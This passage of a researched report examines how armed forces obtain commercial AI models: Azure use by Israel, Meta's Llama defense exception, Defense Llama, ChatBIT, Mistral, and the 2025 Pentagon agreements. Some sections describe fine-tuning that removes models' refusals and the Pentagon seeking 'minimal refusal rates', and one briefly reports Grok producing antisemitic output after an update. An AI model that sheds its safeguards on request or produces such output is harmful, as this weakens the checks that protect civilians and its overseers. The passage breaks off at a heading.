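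Private money funded the headset, and the companies promise to save the armed forces billions of dollars by using components "originally built for commercial use." The finished headset's purpose is obvious when a soldier is wearing it, but a rival who traced those components to a factory would have trouble telling which were for soldiers and which were for home gamers.

### Israel's use of Azure and OpenAI's models

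The best public evidence on whether a provider can enforce its terms comes from Israel. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press report based on internal company data, found that by March 2024 the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology was almost 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Data stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024.

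+972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reported that the Israeli military's use of Azure's AI services had risen 64-fold by the same month, compared with the month before the war. Translation made up about half of that use in the war's first year, and GPT-4 about a quarter.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no partnership with Israel's military. This may well be true, because the military bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft Azure. An analyst who searched only for contracts with OpenAI would have missed a heavy military user of its models.

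An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure to search transcribed and translated calls and messages, and that analysts could check the results against the military's own targeting systems. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by bad machine translation. The military said that its analysts work with senior officers to examine targets independently. The company data do not show how much any OpenAI model contributed to a strike, because they record the volume of the military's use but not its queries.

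Microsoft (2025) announced in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. It also said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. This is a large gap because, according to +972 Magazine's documents, about a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet.

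Three months later, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls into a separate, customized area of Azure. Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, though it was unclear how much belonged to the unit. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the recordings had helped plan airstrikes in Gaza.

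Microsoft said it had not known of any such surveillance and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, seven weeks after the reports, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reports, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

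Microsoft could cut off these services because they ran on its own cloud, but it had not detected the breach on its own. Its investigators reviewed only business records, such as financial statements and emails, because the company's privacy commitments barred them from opening a customer's files. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information "we could not access." A provider that keeps those commitments can see how much storage and AI a customer uses, and where, but relies on leaks to learn what the customer uses them for.

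Some employees may have known more than headquarters did. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had received clearer hints, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out." Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the subsidiary's head left in May 2026 after Microsoft investigated its work with the ministry. One question was whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

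In June 2026 Microsoft closed the inquiry with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company promised several steps, including stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, a closer look at how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries, and more ways for staff to raise concerns. These steps could help Microsoft refuse a bad contract or hear a warning sooner, but none would let it see what a military customer stores.

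The cutoff may not have stopped the surveillance. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's questions. The Decoder, citing Globes, reported that Israeli defense units had since moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, which had agreed to build data centers in Israel partly to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach.

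The Pentagon is even harder for suppliers to police. It has four cloud suppliers under one contract, so if one objects, it can move some of its work to another. A developer whose model runs on a closed network, inside another company's software, lacks the records of customer usage that Microsoft has and probably cannot turn the service off itself.

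## Open models for defense users, from November 2024

Microsoft cut off services to part of the Israeli military, but Meta can't cut off people who have downloaded Llama, its family of open-weight models. The Llama license banned military use. In November 2024, Meta kept the ban in the text but exempted American defense users. By then, researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early Llama model without permission.

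### What downloading changes

Anyone with suitable hardware can copy an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, to a machine with no internet connection and run it there for as long as the machine lasts, which suits armed forces well. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Kaplan (2025), Meta's chief global affairs officer, told allied governments that they could retrain Llama on their own sensitive data, host it at various levels of classification and load it onto devices in the field. They would not have to send any of the data through an outside AI provider.

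Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that once users have downloaded Llama, the company cannot see what they put into it or what comes out unless they send it to Meta or publish it. Meta may not even know that an army has a copy. Anthropic may also see little of what agencies do with Claude inside Palantir's software, but it knows about that copy because it agreed to supply it.

The license is the only remaining control. If a company breaks it, Meta can sue or withhold help and future permissions. A contractor like Lockheed Martin would take that seriously, but a military laboratory in a rival country has little reason to. RSIS (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, contrasts the strict access controls on closed models with Llama's ban on military applications, which is hard to enforce once the weights are public.

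### Meta's exception for the United States and its allies

Meta's rules for its Llama models forbid using them for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage," and for anything subject to American arms export regulations. On November 4, 2024, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the models were nonetheless available to American agencies working on defense and national security, and to their contractors. His announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), named 14 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Palantir, Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Scale AI, but no defense agency.

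Some uses were routine, such as Oracle's use of Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI was retraining Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Lockheed Martin had added it to its AI Factory, where engineers used it to write code, analyze data and improve business processes, and one of the resulting tools ran on the company's own premises (Lockheed Martin, 2024). A rival that learned Lockheed had a copy of Llama would still not know whether engineers were using it for weapons work or routine administration.

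Clegg argued that one open standard for AI would probably spread around the world, as Linux and Android had, and that it should be American rather than Chinese. This is a reason to get American models adopted everywhere, but the license still forbids most of the world's armies to use them.

Meta soon extended the exception to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider adding more countries in consultation with the US government. The list therefore follows American alliances and shows which governments Meta wants to help, even if rivals ignore the license.

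As with Anthropic's exceptions, outsiders cannot tell from Meta's published policies who is exempt. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which accompanied the 2025 models, repeats the ban and does not mention the exception. It also withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the European Union, so a German defense contractor would seem to need Meta's permission on both counts. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which also contains the ban, was still on the company's developer site after August 2026. Government agencies whose plans the license prohibits can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case.

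### Defense Llama

Scale AI launched a military version of Llama 3 on the day of Clegg's announcement. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), the company had spent the previous year adapting the model. Staff from combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations, already had access to it on classified networks. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes the product as a collaboration with Meta, which had presumably given permission in private while the ban still applied to everyone else. An analyst relying on the license would have wrongly concluded that no military work on Llama was under way, much as readers of OpenAI's old policy were wrong about its work with DARPA.

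Scale retrained the model because commercial versions kept refusing to discuss war. Dan Tadross, the company's head of federal delivery, told DefenseScoop that a commercial model might advise an officer in an exercise to seek a diplomatic solution, and the officer would slam the laptop shut. Scale first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, drawing on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy. It then used human feedback to train the model to write in a suitable tone, with examples based on the intelligence agencies' style guides.

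Tadross demonstrated Defense Llama alongside another commercial model. He asked both which munition would destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian facility. The other model returned an apology and a suggestion to look elsewhere, while Defense Llama gave a long answer that covered the target's hardness, its distance from civilians and the time available. Defense Llama also described Iran's tactics against coalition forces, which the other model flatly refused to do.

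Users of an open model can train such refusals away, as Hickey noted. Scale did so with Meta's cooperation, but the method does not require it. The Llama 4 policy forbids users from removing safety measures, but Meta can enforce that rule no better than the ban on military use. Customers of a closed model have to ask the developer to reduce refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI.

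The quality of Defense Llama's advice is doubtful. Scale's website showed the model recommending guided bombs that an F-35B could drop on a reinforced concrete building while minimizing collateral damage. Munitions experts told The Intercept (2024) that the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, noted that the United States has no 500-pound penetrating bomb, and that nobody could give sound advice knowing only that a building was made of concrete. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said no American targeting team was using such a model to choose weapons.

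Scale replied that the image was never meant to represent the product's real output, and added a caption reading "for demo purposes only." Because the experts had judged an advertisement, their criticism doesn't show how well the model that the military received performs. But N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, said that users without munitions expertise are less likely to notice incorrect technical details, a problem that applies to any model trained to answer such questions.

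### ChatBIT

Three days before Meta announced its exception, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, on a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Six Chinese researchers had described it in a paper that June. Several worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on military dialogue so that it could gather and process intelligence and answer questions relevant to operational decisions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command.

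Despite the timing, Meta had probably planned its exception before the news, because Scale had spent a year working on Defense Llama. Both Defense Llama and the Chinese model are Llama models that developers retrained on military material for intelligence and planning. Meta approved of Defense Llama and prohibited the Chinese project, but the Chinese team went ahead anyway.

According to the Chinese paper, ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. The researchers did not explain how they measured performance or say whether the tool was in service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities.

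Meta answered that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorized and broke its policy. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, also questioned what the researchers had achieved with only 100,000 military dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most models. This comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT started with everything Llama had learned in its original training, and fine-tuning normally needs far less data than training from scratch. Fine-tuning on 100,000 records can easily change what a model talks about and how, but it is unlikely to make a small model much more capable, so Pineau may still have been right to doubt the result.

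Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, who had used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper described using Llama for police intelligence. These projects became public because the researchers published their work. Meta had no usage records in which it could otherwise have found them.

Chinese military researchers also need American models less than they did in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026, open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were getting close to the best American models.

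### OpenAI and later American releases

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Its two-sentence usage policy for gpt-oss-20b requires only that users comply with applicable law. OpenAI forbids customers of its own services to develop weapons, but this policy has no such clause. Khlaaf's objection to the 2024 rewrite, that much weapons work is lawful, applies here too.

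That November, the American military and its contractors were strongly interested in using these models to build secure, offline and customizable systems, according to *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, about a WIRED article. EdgeRunner AI, one of Meta's Llama partners, has further trained gpt-oss-20b for military users. Its version runs on the user's own device, where it can search a set of documents and link its answers to the source passages. Nvidia, which makes chips and also publishes models, and Reflection, an American startup that develops open-weight models, have since reached agreements covering the Pentagon's classified networks.

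Meta has loosened its terms too. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop, under the Apache 2.0 license, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source license that does not restrict how people use the software. Allied armies needed an exception from Meta to use Llama, but under Apache 2.0 the American and Chinese armies have the same rights. On the day of the release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay that presented American open models as vital to competing with Chinese ones, according to Fortune.

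The hardware users need has also become easier to hide. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (October 2026) advertises a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, that runs on high-end Apple desktop computers. An army that ran it this way would not need a data center that satellites could photograph.

### Mistral and the French armed forces

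France was on Meta's 2025 list of approved countries, but its armed forces also turned to a domestic supplier, Mistral. The Paris company publishes the weights of many of its models and sells access to others. In February 2025, it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German maker of military software and drones, to develop vision-language-action models for defense. These models take in images and instructions and produce actions for a machine to carry out.

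In March 2025 AMIAD, the French defense ministry's AI agency, signed a first agreement with Mistral to prepare closer cooperation, the ministry announced. A three-year framework agreement followed on December 16, 2025, according to Army Recognition, a defense news site. Marchandon (2026) reported for Reuters, in *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, that it gives the armed forces access to Mistral's models, software and services. The agreement also covers affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads and does extensive civilian research. Nothing in the announcement links Mistral to the warheads.

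Mistral said it would fine-tune models on defense data and that they would run on France's own infrastructure. The ministry could have downloaded some of Mistral's models without an agreement, as the Chinese team did with Llama, but the agreement also gives it access to Mistral's engineers and unpublished models. Mistral AI's *Advancing defense research with cutting-edge AI technology* (2026) adds joint research on robotics and embedded systems, the computers built into machines. This research is closer to the battlefield than staff work is, and it makes Mistral's role in defense obvious to outsiders.

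### Shared models and untraceable copies

Open release could make military AI less secret. A Chinese analyst can download Llama 3 and measure how often it is wrong, and could retrain it on military texts to estimate what Scale achieved. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this eases the problem of disclosure, because an inspector who examined the original model would learn only what was already public. A rival that can test a model is also less likely to overestimate the threat it poses.

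Outsiders can examine the public Llama model, but it is only the starting point for the military version. Scale keeps Defense Llama inside government systems, and outsiders can't see its training data or the intelligence and command software around it. These are the parts a state would be most reluctant to show an inspector. A shared model also helps attackers, who can look for inputs that mislead the public version and then try them on the military one. This gives armed forces a reason to hide which open model they use.

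The opposing view is that open release removes any way to separate civilian copies from military ones. This is true until a copy is retrained, since the files on a classified server can be identical to those on a student's laptop, and nobody has a list of the copies. For a closed model, the developer or cloud company at least has contracts and some usage records. These could leak, as Microsoft's did, or a government could agree to disclose them. Vaynman and Volpe's proposed AI cartel would struggle with open models, because a company cannot control where its weights go once it has published them.

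Retraining makes Defense Llama different enough from an ordinary model that anyone who could test the two side by side would soon know which was the military version. Hickey expected specialized versions to make military AI easier to identify, and open weights make such versions cheap to build. But the specialized versions run on classified networks, so a rival cannot test them. The case for greater openness is therefore sound for the capabilities of the original model, but openness does not help a rival find out who is using a copy or why.

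Open release may do more to keep military and commercial computing in separate buildings. An army that runs a model on its own servers does not need a commercial data center, so a rival has less reason to suspect one of military use. The French arrangement works this way. American practice is mixed, because Amazon and Microsoft host Llama for government customers in their secure clouds, while IBM also brings it to national security agencies' own data centers, as Clegg reported.

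## Direct Pentagon contracts with AI developers, 2025

By early 2025 the American military could get frontier models from cloud providers, from Palantir or by download, mostly without signing agreements with the developers. In June and July the Pentagon signed agreements directly with four developers, worth up to $200 million each, and described the work in a sentence or two in its public notices. Much more of the text became public in September 2026, when The Intercept reported on over 400 pages of contract documents that it had sued to obtain, which cover much more than access to a model.

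### The four awards

OpenAI's agreement came first, on June 16. The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) describes prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains," where "enterprise" means office and business systems. Anthropic, Google and xAI received almost identically worded agreements on July 14. The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists xAI's award under AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco and does not mention xAI. The office responsible for the award, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), named xAI in an announcement the same day.

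CDAO (2025) wanted help with "agentic AI workflows," in which software carries out the steps of a task. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of an agent that can book a vacation hotel with the user's credit card as well as plan the trip, as a chatbot would. The Pentagon did not specify the missions, but according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025), it had previously expressed interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection. CDAO also said it wanted to make the companies better at understanding and meeting national security needs.

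OpenAI (2025) described the pilot in milder terms, saying it would show how AI could transform the Pentagon's "administrative operations," and gave health care for military families, procurement data and cyber defense as examples. It did not mention warfighting. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that every use had to follow the company's policies, which prohibit developing or using weapons (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025). Those policies still left many warfighting uses open, including intelligence and planning.

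### How a prototype agreement differs from a purchase

All four awards were "other transaction agreements," which are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rules for government purchases. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, says the two sides negotiate terms from a "blank sheet of paper." Companies new to government work like this because they can bargain over intellectual property and avoid building a special accounting system. The report warns that it can also weaken accountability and make it harder for the government to see a contractor's costs. The Pentagon committed more than $18 billion through such agreements in fiscal year 2024, and in March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them the default for programs on its software acquisition track.

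Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the term "prototype" includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes." A company's trial of its existing model on a military task therefore counts as a prototype under this definition.

For a project expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the statute also requires the head of the contracting office to find in writing that the agreement meets the legal conditions and that this form of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the Pentagon must also notify the congressional defense committees at least 30 days in advance. Each of the four agreements had a ceiling below that threshold, but a single agreement for the combined $800 million would have exceeded it.

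Outside auditors have limited access to company records. The head of the Government Accountability Office can normally examine a company's records under any agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments. This rule does not apply if the company has signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, and the Pentagon can waive it after telling Congress why.

For a developer, the most valuable feature may be the possibility of a production contract afterward. If a company was selected competitively and completes its prototype, the Pentagon can award it that contract without another competition. The $200 million limit therefore applies only to the prototype work.

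Few terms in these agreements are standard, so a developer can propose its own limits on use. The Pentagon can reject those limits, as it did with Anthropic's in 2026.

### Ceilings, payments and revenue

As with the Pentagon's cloud contract, the $200 million value of each agreement is an upper limit. The amount the government has legally committed, called an obligation, is usually much less. When the Pentagon signed the four agreements, it obligated $1,999,998 on each, or about 1 percent of the limit. The gap can last for years. Microsoft's contract for an Army headset had a potential value of $21.9 billion, but the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025, according to GAO.

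By March 31, 2026, more than nine months into OpenAI's agreement, the Pentagon had obligated a total of $2.0 million to the company, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a listing compiled from federal contract data. That figure doesn't support the contrast Breaking Defense initially drew between OpenAI's award and Pentagon technology deals that guarantee only a small part of their headline value. By that date, the Pentagon had also moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027, which made it a two-year agreement. Anthropic described its own as a two-year agreement from the start. Public records may leave out classified orders, so actual spending could be higher.

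In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, committed more money in a much less well-known deal, a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training." HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists the agreement's value as $3.5 million, all of it obligated.

The Pentagon contract was small relative to OpenAI's revenue. The week before its June award, OpenAI said its revenue was running at $10 billion a year, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025). The full $200 million would be 2 percent of one year's revenue, or 1 percent a year over two years. At $10 billion a year, OpenAI earned the amount actually obligated in less than two hours. It had also raised $40 billion from investors in March. The ceiling was even smaller relative to Google's much larger revenue, but it could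 have meant more to Anthropic and xAI, whose sales were well below OpenAI's.

By this measure the four developers look nothing like Fairchild Semiconductor, the military-dependent chipmaker in Hickey's comparison. But revenue reflected Fairchild's military role better than it reflects a model developer's. A chipmaker had to manufacture and sell every chip that went into a missile, whereas a developer can install one version of a model on a military network for many thousands of users, at a price that may have little to do with how much they rely on it. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced that all three branches could have Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025). The next month it offered agencies Grok, xAI's model, for 42 cents per organization (GSA, 2025).

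The small payments are reassuring to a foreign government because they mean the developers could afford to refuse the Pentagon. That is some evidence that the companies signed because they wanted the work. But the payments are poor evidence of how much the armed forces use the models.

### What the contracts provide for

The Intercept obtained the four 2025 agreements and later amendments. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes the agreements' purpose as building prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The applications range from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decisions. This purpose is broad enough to cover OpenAI's administrative projects and almost anything else a military does.

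All four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets based on its own uses of AI, its plans for adopting the technology, and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats." These briefings are meant "to inform development / release of technologies" and their application to military problems. The companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and where the field is heading. Google's agreement adds briefings on how America's adversaries use AI, in classified and unclassified settings, and seminars on responsible deployment.

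Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were also to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a realistic scenario. The parties agreed to these exercises and to briefings, but the contracts don't show how many of either took place.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their upcoming models and to help imagine possible threats. The reason given in the contracts is that the developers can see the next wave of AI coming, and their warnings could help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise." Heidy Khlaaf, who criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. She told The Intercept that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favored risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She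 prefers independent assessments.

Khlaaf is right about the incentive, since a company that warns of an arms race is also promoting its products to a military in that race. However, independent testers can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, so the Pentagon has a reason to ask the companies as well. The forecasts also give the American military an early look at what commercial AI will be able to do, which no rival gets.

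According to all four contracts, the exchange should allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The companies are expected to change the models repeatedly in response to what the military learns. Anthropic made a similar public statement at the time of the award, promising working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data."

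Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies machine learning in military conflict, said this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the developers and the Pentagon collaborate. She described engineers working in lockstep with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing." The clauses that The Intercept quotes do not establish that, because they do not mention targeting, and an autonomous system can be a supply truck or a program that repairs a network. Goodfriend also thinks the contracts cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later defended in public. Those limits concern autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A company could therefore refine models for autonomous systems without breaking the limits, but it would have to keep checking which systems it was helping to build.

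OpenAI is on a team competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop swarms of autonomous drones that obey spoken orders. Its models would turn the voice commands into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. OpenAI said this complied with its usage policy. xAI is also competing, separately from OpenAI.

### What the government blacked out

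As the work went on, the Pentagon added items to the list of what it was buying. It released the amended lists but redacted the descriptions of the new items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, which extended the work to classified networks, it also removed the whole "System Oversight" section.

As a result, the public can read how the companies and the Pentagon agreed to work together but not what they built. The Pentagon's notice for OpenAI's award places most of the work in the Washington area, while the HigherGov record lists Las Vegas as the place of performance. Neither location would help a foreign analyst find the data center that runs the model.

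### Models for government users

Three of the four companies advertised special offerings for government customers in the weeks around the awards. Claude Gov is a set of models, whereas OpenAI for Government and Grok for Government are collections of products and services that include some custom models.

Anthropic released the most detail. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists four differences from the ordinary models:

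- Claude Gov refuses less often when a user gives it classified material.
- It understands intelligence and defense documents better.
- It is more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security.
- It interprets cybersecurity data better for intelligence analysts.

Only people who work in classified environments can use Anthropic's Claude Gov models. A person familiar with the models told Nextgov/FCW that they can run at the top secret level (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). Anthropic said that agencies had already deployed them and that they had gone through the same safety testing as every other Claude model.

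Most of these changes adapt the model to an analyst's work, but the first makes it refuse less often when given documents marked secret. An ordinary model may be right to treat such documents with caution, since the user could have stolen them, but intelligence officers read them all day. Anthropic did not say whether Claude Gov also refuses less in other situations, such as when a user asks about weapons. Outsiders cannot test this because they have no access to the model.

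OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government with the June award, bringing its existing public-sector work under one name. Most customers get ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Gov, which run OpenAI's regular models in secure environments. OpenAI also offers custom national security models "on a limited basis," but did not say how these differ from its regular models. It also provides hands-on support and advance notice of coming technology so that agencies can plan.

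A contract version released to The Intercept comes closest to defining "OpenAI Mission Models", describing them as designed for national security and having minimal refusal rates. OpenAI says it rejected that language in a draft, and the Pentagon says the phrase is not in any active contract with the company. Biddle reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed version but later withdrew the confirmation. The text under the same heading in the February 2026 amendment is entirely redacted, so readers cannot compare the two.

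xAI unveiled its line as Grok for Government, though its website now calls it xAI for Government. xAI (2025) promised custom models for national security, engineers with security clearances, and versions that would soon run on classified systems. It also offered Grok 4, its newest commercial model at the time. Albon noted that Grok had recently produced a series of racist and antisemitic comments after an update, and had called itself "MechaHitler." A government customer that uses the commercial model takes on this sort of risk, since a change made for the public can alter the tool on an official's desk. xAI did not explain how its custom versions would avoid it.

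Google announced no separate model. It offered the Pentagon its own AI chips, its Agentspace software for building agents, and access to its entire AI infrastructure in the contiguous United States (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). Google also had isolated cloud systems approved for secret and top secret data, where military jobs run apart from commercial work. If the Pentagon used the wider infrastructure, any large Google data center in the lower 48 states might at some point run military work, and a rival would have little chance of learning which ones did.

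A government version can also differ from the public one only in how it handles data. ChatGPT Mil, which the Pentagon announced later, keeps users' data inside its own environment and does not use it for training, according to Fortune (2026). This protects secrets but does not adapt the model itself for military use.

Claude Gov comes closest to a recognizably military model, but the armed forces also use ordinary models. In the announcement promoting Claude Gov to the Pentagon, Anthropic also promoted Claude for Enterprise, its product for businesses. CDAO described its approach as "commercial-first" and was already supplying general-purpose models to military headquarters and embedding models in Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence software.

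### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

On June 13, 2025, three days before OpenAI's award, the Army swore in four technology executives as officers to form Detachment 201, also known as the Executive Innovation Corps. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI who was advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab; and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. According to Task & Purpose, Bosworth said the number comes from the code a web server returns when it has created something new.

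All four became lieutenant colonels, an unusually high rank for people joining directly from civilian life. They serve part-time as senior advisers on specific projects. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) says their work will support a reorganization meant to make the force "leaner, smarter, and more lethal."

The Pentagon has taken advice from civilian scientists and businesspeople since the Second World War, more recently through bodies such as the Defense Innovation Board. The new advisers wear the uniform, according to Military Times' *Tech execs enlist in Army Reserve for new innovation detachment* (2025). As officers, they have sworn an oath and have a place in the chain of command, whereas outside advisers can leave whenever the relationship becomes awkward. The Army commissioned a second group in June 2026, according to its *Army commissions second cohort of tech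 executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026).

The commissions belong to the individuals and do not put their companies under military command. The Army's announcement does not connect them with the CDAO awards, and two of the three companies whose serving executives joined, Meta and Palantir, were not among the four recipients. Even so, a foreign intelligence service would find the commissions hard to ignore, because a photograph of OpenAI's product chief taking a military oath is easier to find and understand than a contract notice. Weil decided what OpenAI built for the public, so a rival might naturally suspect that the Army's needs now influenced those decisions, and Weil would find it difficult to prove otherwise.

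### Supplier or development partner

A company is a supplier when it sells the Pentagon a standard product, and a development partner when the two develop the technology together. The 2025 agreements contain both kinds of terms, and some terms could fit either description.

Any large software customer expects access to existing models, secure hosting, user training and technical support. The federal deals for Claude and Grok were supply deals of this kind, even though xAI assigned engineers to help agencies use Grok. Briefings on a model's performance are also part of ordinary supply, since vendors give them routinely. The companies' usage policies are too, since they set conditions on a product without involving the customer in designing it.

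The relationship becomes a partnership when information from the military can change what the company makes. Fine-tuning on Pentagon data can change a particular prototype, and repeated refinement can change models over a longer period. Briefings on missions and threats, which an ordinary seller wouldn't receive, can also affect what the company decides to develop or release. The companies influence the Pentagon in turn by advising it on its AI strategy, which helps define the demand they will later meet.

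Risk forecasts and on-site engineers are harder to classify. Warning a customer about a product's faults is part of selling it responsibly, but working together to forecast what an enemy might do with next year's models is closer to defense planning. Engineers who install software are support staff, but those who work alongside a military command, as OpenAI's may do under the 2026 amendment, will inevitably learn what the command needs and bring some of that knowledge back to their company.

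The contract language quoted by The Intercept does not make clear whether refinements go into a separate government version or into the models that everyone uses. Even under a strict rule against training on military data, the Pentagon work could still affect the public models. A company that holds the Pentagon's test datasets can score its ordinary models on military tasks during development, and may then prefer the design that scores better. The public would get a slightly different product with no way of knowing why.

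Breaking Defense described the awards as money for widely available commercial technology instead of custom military research by traditional defense contractors. That was a fair reading of what the Pentagon had announced, and the small obligations still support it, since $2 million pays for only a modest amount of engineering. The contract terms suggest a partnership involving joint development, but the parties may have used only some of those terms, and the projects so far appear to be the size of pilots.

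For arms control, the form of these agreements matters more than their size. Vaynman and Volpe argued that inspections are harder to accept when they would expose unrelated military secrets. Before 2025, a foreign inspector at an AI developer's offices would mainly have threatened the company's commercial secrets. Under these agreements, those offices may also hold notes from threat briefings, test data drawn from military tasks and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. Washington would therefore have a strong reason to keep the inspector out.

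## The dispute over "any lawful use", 2026

The 2025 agreements let developers negotiate how the military could use their models. In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to demand terms allowing "any lawful use" from every AI supplier. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of its models. By early March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from some or all defense work on security grounds. By then OpenAI had announced a new deal with the Pentagon.

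### The January strategy

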